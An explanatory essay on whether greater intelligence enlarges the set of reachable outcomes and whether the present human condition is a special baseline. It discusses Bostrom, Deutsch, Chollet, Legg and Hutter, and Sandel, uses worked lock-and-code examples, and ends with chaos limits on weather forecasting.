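# Whether Greater Intelligence Enlarges the Reachable Future, and Whether the Present Human Condition Is a Special Baseline

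## What are the two claims?

Writing on human enhancement and on artificial intelligence often joins two claims. The first, the reach claim, is that agents with more intelligence can bring about outcomes that agents with less cannot. The second, the baseline claim, is that the abilities and conditions humans have today are one point on a long scale and have no special standing in judging whether a change is an improvement.

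Both claims appear in the literature of transhumanism, a loose movement in favour of using technology to extend human lifespans and faculties. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee lacks the brainpower to understand human philosophy or society, and humans may be similarly limited compared with beings of much greater capacities. This comparison supports the reach claim. Bostrom also writes that current humanity "need not be the endpoint of evolution", which concerns the baseline claim. Several writers accept one claim and deny the other without contradicting themselves, though an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the other.

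### Possible, reachable and reached outcomes

A cyclist has forgotten the code to her four-digit lock. An open lock a minute from now is a *possible* outcome, meaning a state of the world that the laws of nature allow, whether or not anyone could bring it about. One of the ten thousand codes opens the lock, and nothing in physics prevents her from dialling it, but that doesn't mean she can find it in time. If each try takes two seconds, she has a 0.3 per cent chance of opening the lock in a minute, after 30 codes, and an 18 per cent chance in an hour, after 1,800. Trying all ten thousand would take a little over five and a half hours, while a bolt cutter would get the lock open in a few seconds.

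So we can answer "can she open it?" only after we specify the agent, the resources, the deadline and the required probability. An outcome is *reachable* for an agent if the agent could bring it about with given resources, by a given deadline, with at least a stated probability. If the cyclist has only her bare hands and the required probability is one half, an open lock is reachable in three hours but not in one.

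"Could" here means that the agent would succeed, with the stated probability, if it tried, using what it knows or can find out in time. By this definition, she could not open the lock at once, because she does not know the right digits, even though her fingers are able to dial them. A definition that ignored what the agent knows would imply that almost anyone could type out the proof of an unsolved theorem.

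A *reached* outcome is one that happens. Many reachable outcomes are never reached; the cyclist, for example, may decide to take the bus. A passer-by who spins the dials and hits the code on the first try has reached an outcome that was not reachable for him at any sensible probability.

The *reachable set* of an agent is the collection of all outcomes reachable for it. Its members are reachable one at a time and not always together (an evening at the opera and the same evening on a night train can both belong to it). Write S(A) for the reachable set of agent A, and let A be more intelligent than B while resources, deadline and required probability stay the same for both. The reach claim then has a weak and a strong version:

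- Weak: S(A) contains at least one outcome that S(B) does not.
- Strong: S(A) contains everything in S(B), and something more.

The weak version allows that the more intelligent agent might lose some outcomes while gaining others. Saying that intelligence "enlarges" the reachable set suggests either the strong version or a way of measuring the size of the two sets, and the word alone does not provide such a measure.

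The lock also shows when a difference in intelligence matters. A cyclist who works out that she always uses calendar dates has 366 codes left to try, which takes about twelve minutes. If a machine chose the code at random, there is no pattern to work out, and a very intelligent person has the same 18 per cent chance of opening the lock within an hour as everybody else. The dispute is over levels of intelligence above the present human one, since hardly anyone denies that humans reach outcomes that chimpanzees cannot.

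### Three accounts of intelligence

How much the reach claim asserts depends on what "more intelligent" means. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), traces the idea to AIXI, Hutter's earlier model of an ideal agent, and notes that the two men examined more than 70 other definitions. Their formal version gives every agent π a score:

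$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

An environment μ is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, from a coin-guessing game to chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

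Something close to the weak version of the reach claim follows from this. All the weights are positive, so an agent with a higher score must have a higher expected reward than its rival in at least one environment. But that environment may be nothing like the actual world, and the difference may be too small to raise any outcome above the required probability. The strong version does not follow. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played only chess, with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. The simple program scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many environments, but Deep Blue would still beat it at chess.

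Legg and Hutter's second example involves luck. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, an intelligent player has learned to answer yes every time. In that round, without warning, the man shoots anyone who answers yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may answer no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, so an intelligent player can still fail in a particular case.

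They also leave limits on computing resources out of the definition. They argue that if a rat learned and solved problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human. But an agent's reachable set depends on its resources and deadlines, so we can't tell from a high score what the agent can do by a given deadline. AIXI, for example, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it.

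Efficiency is central to the account of François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, then a researcher at Google. He objects to equating intelligence with skill, because a designer can "buy" any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Intelligence on his account is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task in some chosen range he takes, roughly,

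$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and averages the results, with more weight on the tasks that matter more. Priors are the relevant information a system starts with. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the later situations depart from what sufficed in training.

Suppose two people with similar backgrounds take up Portuguese, and one needs 300 hours to hold a conversation while the other needs 600. With 400 hours available, only the quicker learner reaches that goal, but with 700 both do. On Chollet's account, then, the claim that greater intelligence enlarges the reachable future is most secure when practice or time is short, and it weakens as they become plentiful. He separately defines a system's potential as what it could achieve after the best possible training, and a more efficient learner need not have higher potential.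 He regards human intellect as highly specialised. For example, people looking for the longest route through a set of points, instead of the shortest, do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, although he argues in a later post that improvement levels off near an optimum. The blogger Alex Towell quotes and disputes that post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

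In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. He also objects that Chollet measures a task's difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs that solve it, which depend on the programming language. In Gurevich's example, changing the language moves the generalisation difficulty of the same task from 1/100 to almost 1. Legg and Hutter concede a similar weakness in their own measure, where changing the reference computer can alter the relative scores of two agents.

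The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of language. They too understand intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are many kinds of goal and environment, and no privileged way of sorting and weighting them, so any formula that produces a single score has an equally plausible alternative that produces a very different one. A system can therefore be far above humans in one respect and below them in another, with no fact about which is more intelligent overall. Human abilities are uneven too. People acquire language easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

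On this nonlinear account, many comparisons of the form "A is more intelligent than B" have no definite truth value, and the reach claim does not apply to those pairs. If A does at least as well as B at everything and better at something, the comparison needs no arbitrary weights, and the strong version holds almost by definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect artificial systems to have mixed profiles instead, in which case each party reaches outcomes that the other does not. Their account also affects the wording of the baseline claim, since "one point on a long scale" presupposes a scale. The claim could instead place present humans in one region of a space with many dimensions.

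Within a single species, the loss from using one scale may be smaller. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Gurevich reports that this finding is among the best replicated in psychology. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this correlation in humans is little evidence about minds built differently. All three accounts fit a broad definition of intelligence as the ability to find and carry out ways of achieving goals across many kinds of situation, which doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity.

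### Three senses of "special baseline"

A baseline is the state from which someone measures a gain or a loss. A salary of 2,000 is a gain measured from 1,800 and a loss measured from 2,200. People who call the present human condition a special baseline are saying there is a reason to measure from it, and they may have any of three reasons in mind.

People who treat the present human condition as a special baseline may think it is the best level, so that a move in either direction makes things worse. A tuned piano is at its best in this sense, even though it drifts out of tune without maintenance and no one has a duty to keep it tuned. The reversal test asks someone who opposes raising a quantity whether lowering it would be good. It applies only to this sense of a special baseline.

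Or they may think that the present level deserves protection. A listed building is protected even if an architect could design a better one for the plot, and even if its roof would fall in without repairs.

The remaining possibility is that the present level is the default, meaning that it will continue if nobody acts. This is a prediction and implies no approval. Doctors use this kind of baseline when they compare a treatment with the course of the untreated illness, and they don't suppose that the illness is good or should be preserved.

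The baseline claim in its full form denies all three. Someone can deny that present humans are at the best level and still hold that their condition deserves protection, and much of the disagreement over enhancement is about that combination. Writers on artificial intelligence also use "special" in a sense unrelated to value. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) calls human intelligence "nothing special" while denying that it is a tipping point beyond which machine intelligence would advance rapidly. He places it on a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, a view compatible with thinking that human life deserves protection.

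### Neither claim entails the other

Suppose that beings more intelligent than humans could cure every disease and compose music that no human could follow. Existing human ways of life could still have a claim to be kept, because what an agent can do does not determine what it ought to leave alone. So the reach claim can be true while the baseline claim is false.

The baseline claim can be true even if the reach claim is false. Suppose that no being could ever reach more than humans can. The present might still be an unremarkable point on the scale. Bostrom notes that life expectancies of twenty years were once common. People with much the same brains now live much longer, and their descendants may look back on today's condition as we look back on those short lives.

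To conclude from the reach claim that more intelligence would be *better*, one must also assume that some of the newly reachable outcomes are improvements, that the agent will choose those over the others, and that whatever disappears along the way will not outweigh them. The baseline claim bears mainly on the last assumption.

Bostrom accepts both claims. He describes the human mode of being as "a minute subspace" of what physics permits, and he denies that the human level of ability is privileged. But he argues that it would be wrong to painlessly kill everyone alive and substitute similar people, because human beings are not disposable.

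The physicist David Deutsch rejects the reach claim for levels above the human one. In *The Theory of Everything*, he defends the idea that one person could understand everything that anyone understands, because understanding depends on having the right theories, not on memorising facts. An essay on his work, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, quotes his view that any transformation the laws of nature do not forbid "is achievable, given the right knowledge". He thinks humans can create any such knowledge, though this claim concerns what they can reach without a deadline. But he does not see the present as final. He told the science writer John Horgan that "We shall always be at the beginning of infinity", as quoted in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*.

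The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, grants that genetics may soon let people enhance their muscles, memories and moods. In the later book of the same name, Sandel objects that people who attempt this fail to appreciate the "gifted character" of human powers. His objection would hold even if enhancement were safe and fairly shared. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas also defends what nature has given, arguing that a person whose traits somebody else designed may be less free to regard her life as her own.

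In 2016, Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he was unsure by how much. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to whatever limits exist, and little reason to think it is far below them.

| | Does intelligence above the human level reach more? | Is the present special? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes, probably far more | No |
| Deutsch | No; humans can already reach everything possible | No |
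| Sandel and Habermas | It may | Yes; what is given has standing |
| Walsh | Yes, but limits may lie near the human level | Not as a tipping point; protection not discussed |

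## Why would greater intelligence make more outcomes reachable?

Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* uses a drawing of nested regions to illustrate the claim that greater intelligence makes more outcomes reachable. Each region contains the modes of being accessible to one group, where a mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life. The animal region lies inside the human one, which lies inside the transhuman one, which lies inside the posthuman one. Transhumans are moderately enhanced people on the way to becoming posthumans, who have at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can attain. Together, the regions fill only part of a larger space that contains everything physics permits. According to its caption, the drawing is not to scale, so it doesn't show how much each step would add.

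The regions contain ways of living and feeling, whereas a reachable set contains states of the world that an agent could bring about. One can grow without the other. Someone who woke up able to smell as well as a dog would have many new experiences but might be able to do very little that they couldn't do before. It is also doubtful that the animal region fits inside the human one for experiences. Bostrom mentions animals with sonar and a magnetic sense, and if those animals have experiences that no human has, part of the animal region should lie outside the human one. The nesting is more plausible for outcomes, because people can build sonar devices even though they lack the sense.

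### What the chimpanzee comparison supports

A chimpanzee could not understand quantum mechanics even if it had another century to learn. Bostrom's comparison shows that a difference between minds can make an outcome reachable for one species but not another. Humans might not notice what they are missing, just as a chimpanzee has no idea that telescopes could be built. Bostrom wonders whether philosophers have failed to agree on the big traditional questions because human brains are not capable of answering them, although the questions could equally be badly posed.

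The comparison applies to minds above the human level only if intelligence explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and a similar gap could exist between humans and those minds. Deutsch denies that there could be another such gap. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) questions whether intelligence explains the first one. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and that a single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

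Large groups of people built Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, using knowledge inherited from earlier generations. Culture's role in enlarging the set of outcomes humans can reach is hard to separate from that of intelligence, because a chimpanzee raised in human culture does not learn to design colliders. Comparing humans with chimpanzees therefore supports the qualified claim that intelligence makes more outcomes reachable when combined with inherited knowledge and cooperation. Carlsmith adds that non-human agents could also form groups and use technology.

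### The limits of brains

Carlsmith's other argument starts from the physical limits of the human brain, which human thought depends on even when people work in groups and with machines. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> connections. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull.

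Other systems need not share these limits. Computer chips can run at 2 billion cycles a second, about ten million times the rate at which neurons fire, and optical links carry signals about a million times faster than nerves. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Machines need not tire after hours of work or decline after decades, and people can copy and edit them far more easily than brains.

These ratios alone don't show that machines can be more intelligent than people, since a pocket calculator also switches much faster than a neuron but can't plan. Carlsmith concludes only that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, and that systems without the brain's constraints could very likely learn, communicate and solve problems much better than people. He also cites the variation in ability among humans and between species, and the tasks, such as calculation and game-playing, at which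 machines had matched or beaten people by 2021. Physics limits machines too, but we have no reason to expect those limits to be the same as the limits of a brain that has to fit in a skull.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, remembering and communicating. He explicitly excludes success at achieving objectives from the definition. If "more intelligent" just meant "achieves more", it would be true by definition that greater intelligence makes more outcomes reachable. On his usage, it is a substantive claim that better planning and learning helped people dig the Bingham Canyon Mine, one of the largest holes anyone has made.

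His list mixes limits of the agent, such as the signalling speed of neurons, with limits on its resources, such as energy. If a warehouse of processors running on several megawatts can reach more outcomes than a brain running on 20 watts, the extra power may explain part of the difference. The reach claim compares agents with the same resources, so the most relevant limits on the list are those that would still hold a brain back if it had the same power supply as the processors.

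### The containment argument

There is also a general argument that needs no facts about brains. Call a *plan* a complete course of action, including the thinking that goes into it and what to do when a step fails. Let A be more intelligent than B, and suppose that every plan B can find and carry out is also open to A. Then A's reachable set contains B's:

$$\text{Plans}(B) \subseteq \text{Plans}(A) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(B) \subseteq S(A)$$

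Suppose an outcome is reachable for B. By definition, B has a plan that brings it about with at least the required probability. A has that plan too, and if it works as well when A carries it out, the outcome is also reachable for A. The same argument applies to every outcome in S(B), so S(A) contains them all.

The proof is short because its premises carry most of the weight:

- A can imitate B.
- A and B have the same resources and the same time.
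- The world does not respond to which of them is acting.

Imitation can fail for physical reasons. A human can work out how a chimpanzee climbs a tree and still be unable to follow it. Some abilities also exclude each other. Bostrom observes that nobody who can easily break any habit can also have habits that are hard to break. A woman who saves money only because she can't break the habit would lose that safeguard if an enhancement gave her full control over her habits.

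*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) describes two ways in which one machine could imitate another. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst does. The *repertoire* of a programmable constructor is the set of tasks that people could program it to perform. Such a machine could mimic another by building a copy of it and giving the copy the work. Apart from the fixed amount of resources needed to build the copy, the job would take about as many resources as it took the original machine. Deutsch also imagines joining two robots through a device that gives each task to the appropriate one, so that the combination can do everything either robot could do alone. An agent that becomes more intelligent by adding to its old abilities, while leaving them intact, can easily imitate its former self.

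A computer that simulates another computer step by step may need far more steps than the original. If the number of steps is squared, a task of 1,000 steps takes a million, and the simulation misses any deadline that falls in between. Deutsch accepts that no computer would count as universal if its tasks came with limits on time and memory. So an agent that can eventually imitate another may still be too slow to meet a deadline that the other can meet.

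Thinking also takes time. If A deliberates for an hour over a choice that B makes in a minute, A can still reach all of B's outcomes only if it can decide in a minute when it has to. The world also sometimes responds to who is acting, as when a casino bars a skilled card counter but lets a poor player stay.

Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that A can reach every outcome B can, and the two might reach exactly the same outcomes. The strong version of the reach claim also requires that at least one of A's additional plans can produce an outcome that none of B's plans can.

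### A lock with 1,000 tries

An heir inherits a strongbox with a six-digit lock that jams for good after 1,000 tries. There are a million possible codes, so if she guesses blindly, she has a 0.1 per cent chance of opening it. Dialling faster would not improve her chance. But each digit she can deduce, say from the previous owner's letters, cuts the number of remaining codes by a factor of ten.

| Digits deduced | Codes left | Chance of opening the box | Longest search, at two seconds a try |
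|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 33 minutes, then the lock jams |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 33 minutes, then the lock jams |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10% | 33 minutes, then the lock jams |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% | 33 minutes |
| 4 | 100 | 100% | just over 3 minutes |

Suppose we call an outcome reachable when its probability is at least one half. Deducing two digits makes the heir a hundred times more likely to open the box, but her chance is still below one half, so her reachable set doesn't grow. Deducing the third digit makes opening the box reachable, and the fourth saves her half an hour. With a threshold of 5 per cent, opening the box becomes reachable at the second digit. An agent's reachable set can therefore stay the same while its reasoning steadily improves, then grow suddenly, and the point at which it grows depends partly on the threshold we choose.

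Tries can replace deductions, and a thousand tries can replace three deduced digits. The heir would need to deduce all six digits if the lock allowed only one try, and none if it allowed a million. The table also assumes that her deductions are right. If she is only 90 per cent sure of the three digits and uses all her tries on codes that contain them, her chance of opening the lock is 90 per cent, because none of those thousand codes will work if she is wrong.

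With unlimited tries, every agent opens the lock. A methodical person who never slept would try every code in 23 days. A monkey spinning the dials at random would take longer, but it would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting the code within three million spins.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can understand, so greater intelligence could add only speed and memory. On this view, the difference between a human mind and any more powerful one would be like the difference between the heir with four digits and the heir with three.

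In a passage quoted in the newsletter article *Travelling at the speed of light*, Deutsch sorts all conceivable transformations of physical objects into three kinds. Some are forbidden by the laws of nature, such as faster-than-light communication. Some happen by themselves, as when stars form out of hydrogen. The rest, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, happen only where the necessary knowledge exists. Deutsch argues that technology could achieve any transformation the laws of nature allow, given the right knowledge. If a transformation were impossible to achieve whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. He says regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one, so the transformation would be forbidden after all.

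One could question whether every regularity has an explanation. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch allows that nobody may ever perform some possible task beyond a certain accuracy, and that this may be an accident. Even if we grant the whole argument, it concerns what the right knowledge would achieve and leaves open who could create that knowledge, so Bostrom could accept the argument. Chimpanzees, for example, live under the same laws as we do, and the knowledge of how to build a telescope would work for them too if they could acquire it.

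So Deutsch needs a separate argument that humans can create all the knowledge there is. In an interview that the podcaster Patel published as *David Deutsch*, he argues that brains are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Differences in hardware therefore come down to speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch responds similarly to the suggestion that love or mathematical insight requires special hardware. If a person lacked that hardware, an artificial device could compute the signals it would have sent to the rest of the brain, and the person would then have the ability.

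He even guesses that someone could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by intricately changing its neurons, although he thinks this would be highly immoral. If he is right, the chimpanzee comparison is much weaker. Apes would be missing a program, and a creature that has it may have nothing further to acquire. Similarly, ten digits are enough to write every whole number in place-value notation, and a thousand different digits would let us write the same numbers more briefly but no new ones.

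Patel doubts that human brains are so easy to expand, and he thinks people already differ in what they can explain. He cites a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that a difference affecting so many people must be one of software. He says they lack certain ideas and may not want to go through the process of acquiring them, just as the writer Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel finds it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, and points to the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart. Deutsch answers that the scores could have some common cause that nobody has thought to control for, such as how adults treat a child at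 a certain age.

His answer relies on an unidentified cause, while Patel's explanation is fairly simple, so Patel has the stronger argument. But the definition of a reachable outcome doesn't depend on which of them is right. If a person could master quantum computing only after decades in a different culture, she can't reach that outcome this year, whether the obstacle is in her neurons or her upbringing.

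Deutsch also offers much less support for the universality of explainers than for the universality of computers, which is an established result for computers with unlimited memory. He writes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that several levels of universality could conceivably exist between an artificial intelligence and a universal explainer. He knows of no plausible argument that they do, and he "tentatively" assumes that they don't.

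The universal constructor, a machine that people could program to perform every task that physics allows, also remains a conjecture. *Constructor Theory* argues only that it is plausible. Humans could instruct robots to do whatever humans can do, so there would be a robot with the whole human repertoire. If some possible task lay outside that repertoire, other beings would presumably have to create the knowledge for it. Their robots could do the task, and Deutsch sees no law of nature that would prevent combining their robots with ours. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) still introduces the universal constructor as an assumption.

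The argument about combining robots doesn't support human universality, because it would hold even if the other beings supplied knowledge that humans could never have created.

### Could some ideas be closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. He thinks humans may be closed in this way to the theory that would explain how brains give rise to consciousness. The physicist Edward Witten expects consciousness to remain a mystery. When Horgan put Witten's view to Deutsch, Deutsch replied that nothing worth understanding will remain a mystery forever.

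Deutsch gives his reasons in a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the passage. If Rees means that our brains lack speed or memory, Deutsch says, we can make up for this with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If Rees means that we might not understand something even with such help, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

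The charge of supernaturalism is premature, because "inexplicable to humans" implies "inexplicable" only if humans can explain everything explicable, which is what Deutsch set out to show. McGinn claims that one kind of natural organ has a limit. The theory we can't grasp could be entirely naturalistic, and another species might understand it. But defenders of cognitive closure have no decisive case either. As a commenter in the discussion observes, a human can't give an example of something that humans can't think of. The problem of consciousness remains unsolved, but that is consistent both with closure and with someone solving it in 300 years.

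Several commenters respond to the reply's point about speed and memory. One argues that a limit of quantity can become a limit of kind, because bounded memory restricts which theories a mind can hold at all. Another says that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably compute a certain gigantic number and still not understand the result. A third says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why he was doing it. He grants that a future version of himself with added brain hardware might understand anything, but says that version still couldn't explain it all to him as he is now. A defender of Deutsch replies that people can create all the memory they need as they need it.

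Bostrom concedes a good deal to Deutsch. He says that posthuman thinking is impossible for us only because we lack the brainpower, just as we cannot picture a 200-dimensional sphere or read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. He does not assume that posthuman minds would do anything a computer could not, or that they would have concepts that no finite sentence in our languages could express. So a person with a pencil could in principle work through a posthuman's thoughts step by step.

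By Carlsmith's lower figure, a mind the size of ours has 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If each passes on one signal a second, and the person with the pencil works through one signal a second, he will need 10<sup>14</sup> seconds, or more than three million years, to work through a single second of thought. When he finishes, he may have the right answer on paper without understanding it.

A lack of understanding often does no harm. A technician can follow the instructions for making a vaccine without knowing why it works, and the vaccine will be just as good. Closure rules out outcomes that consist in a human grasping something beyond human understanding. It also rules out outcomes that require instructions a human could find only by grasping such a thing, unless another agent provides the instructions.

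Deutsch's proposal to add hardware changes the agent we are asking about. If a woman can grasp a theory only after surgeons connect processors to her brain, she has become more intelligent, meaning better at finding ways to achieve her goals. Her case is therefore an example of greater intelligence making more outcomes reachable. Deutsch can still say that no species has to remain below another forever, but that is a claim about what humans could become.

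### New outcomes, or the same outcomes sooner?

The doctors who treated plague patients in 1348 were universal explainers, if Deutsch is right. The laws of nature already allowed antibiotics to treat plague. But the patients had days to live, and it took nearly 600 years for anyone to discover a drug that would have saved them.

Deutsch accounts for time by classifying transformations as forbidden or achievable "in a given time with given resources". In *The Principle of Optimism*, an online extract from the ninth chapter of the same book, he argues that a cure must exist for almost every disease, because a sick person is a physical object and no law of physics forbids making that person healthy. When people try to improve things and fail, he says, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time". This explains the deaths in 1348, but it also implies that knowledge gained later could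 not help those patients.

In constructor theory, a task is possible if no law of physics limits how accurately a constructor could perform it. *Constructor theory of time* (Deutsch and Marletto, 2025) states that such specifications "cannot refer to time". The theory therefore covers what is possible, but not what anyone can reach by a given date.

Two of Deutsch's other concepts are closer to reachability. The *pharaonic* version of a task includes obtaining the materials and building the constructor, so whether anyone can perform it depends partly on local conditions. An entity's *wealth* is the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge, which is much like its reachable set when the deadline is too short for learning anything. Deutsch never claims that all universal explainers are equally wealthy. If two start with the same wealth, the one that creates useful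 knowledge faster will soon be able to do things the other cannot yet do.

To state this exactly, let T<sub>A</sub>(o) be the earliest deadline by which outcome o is reachable for agent A, and let it be infinite if o never becomes reachable. Define T<sub>B</sub>(o) in the same way. For a given deadline d, the outcomes that A can reach and B cannot are those for which

$$T_A(o) \le d < T_B(o)$$

If T<sub>B</sub>(o) is finite, B eventually reaches the same outcome as A, only later. If it is infinite, the outcome is one that only A can reach, however long we wait. Closure would make T<sub>B</sub>(o) infinite for some outcomes. So would an opportunity that expires, even if B is a universal explainer. For example, doctors eventually learned to treat plague, but a patient who died before then could never recover.

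The strongbox combines both kinds of case. More time doesn't help an heir who can only guess, because the lock jams after 1,000 tries. It does help an heir who would eventually work out the three digits, as long as she thinks before she starts dialling. With no deadline, a slow heir and a quick one both open the box. With a one-week deadline, only the quick one opens it if the slow one needs a month to work out the digits.

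Even when a lock allows unlimited tries, it can be misleading to say that a more intelligent person would only open it sooner. Trying every 20-digit code at two seconds each would take about six trillion years, more than 400 times the age of the universe. Someone who deduced fourteen of the digits would need at most 23 days. Strictly speaking, she reaches the same outcome sooner, but no person or civilisation could wait for the full search. Deutsch grants the point for some mathematical problems. He tells Patel that there are versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns, that we could not solve in the age of the universe.

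How often greater intelligence makes new outcomes reachable therefore depends on how long B can keep trying and how many opportunities expire in the meantime. Bostrom says that seven or eight decades are often too short for a scholar or a city planner to complete even one major project, so thinking faster can determine whether a person finishes at all. A civilisation that passes on its knowledge can keep trying for much longer, so a quicker mind would more often just bring forward outcomes it would have reached anyway. But a later cure can't save people who have already died, and a civilisation can't keep trying if it is destroyed.

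## What can no intelligence reach?

A *ceiling* is a level of performance on a task that no amount of intelligence can exceed. An agent at the ceiling cannot reach more outcomes on that task by becoming more intelligent. Chaos, the resources that computation requires, the laws of physics and the rules of some games all create ceilings.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that even an arbitrarily powerful mind has to start from measurements, and no measurement is exact. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting point grows exponentially until the forecast is worthless.

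Let δ be the initial error and λ the rate at which it grows, so that after a time t the error is δe<sup>λt</sup>. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δe<sup>λT</sup> equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is about 0.46 per day. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately then lengthens the horizon by (ln 10)/λ, or about five days. Each further five days requires another factor of ten, so an extra month requires a factor of a million. Even if every instrument on Earth were accurate to one part in a billion, the error would grow as large as the quantity being measured in 30 doublings, or 45 days.

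Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, after which a guess from local climate records does better. That is about right for a single forecast today. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, also put the current limit at around ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. They ran the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) many times from slightly different starting points. With realistic errors in the starting points, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as randomly chosen weather. With errors a tenth of that size, they took 14 or 15 days.

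The simple formula is too generous about any further improvement, because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. They begin in small, short-lived processes such as thunderstorms and spread to larger scales. Zhang and colleagues describe this with the equation

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (a\varepsilon + b)(1 - \varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of large-scale errors, and b is the growth that small-scale processes feed in. If b were zero, a forecaster could extend the horizon as far as she liked by making the initial error small enough. With b above zero, the error grows even if it starts at nothing. Solving the equation from ε = 0 gives the longest possible horizon, with Δ now also a share of the maximum:

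$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{a+b}\,\ln\frac{a\Delta + b}{b\,(1-\Delta)}$$

Zhang and colleagues estimate that after the first tenfold improvement in the accuracy of a forecast's starting point, even vast further improvement might extend the forecast by only hours or minutes. The meteorologist Craig, in slides for an ECMWF workshop, gives similar figures of 8.5 days with current errors and 13 at best. The researchers Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and experiments behind Zhang and colleagues' estimate, according to the *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

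In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from past weather data. For dates in 2020, they compared its forecasts with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to shrink the difference. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 forecasts with starting states tuned against 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33. They argue that if the two-week limit were strict, no starting state would let a model follow the real weather for a month.

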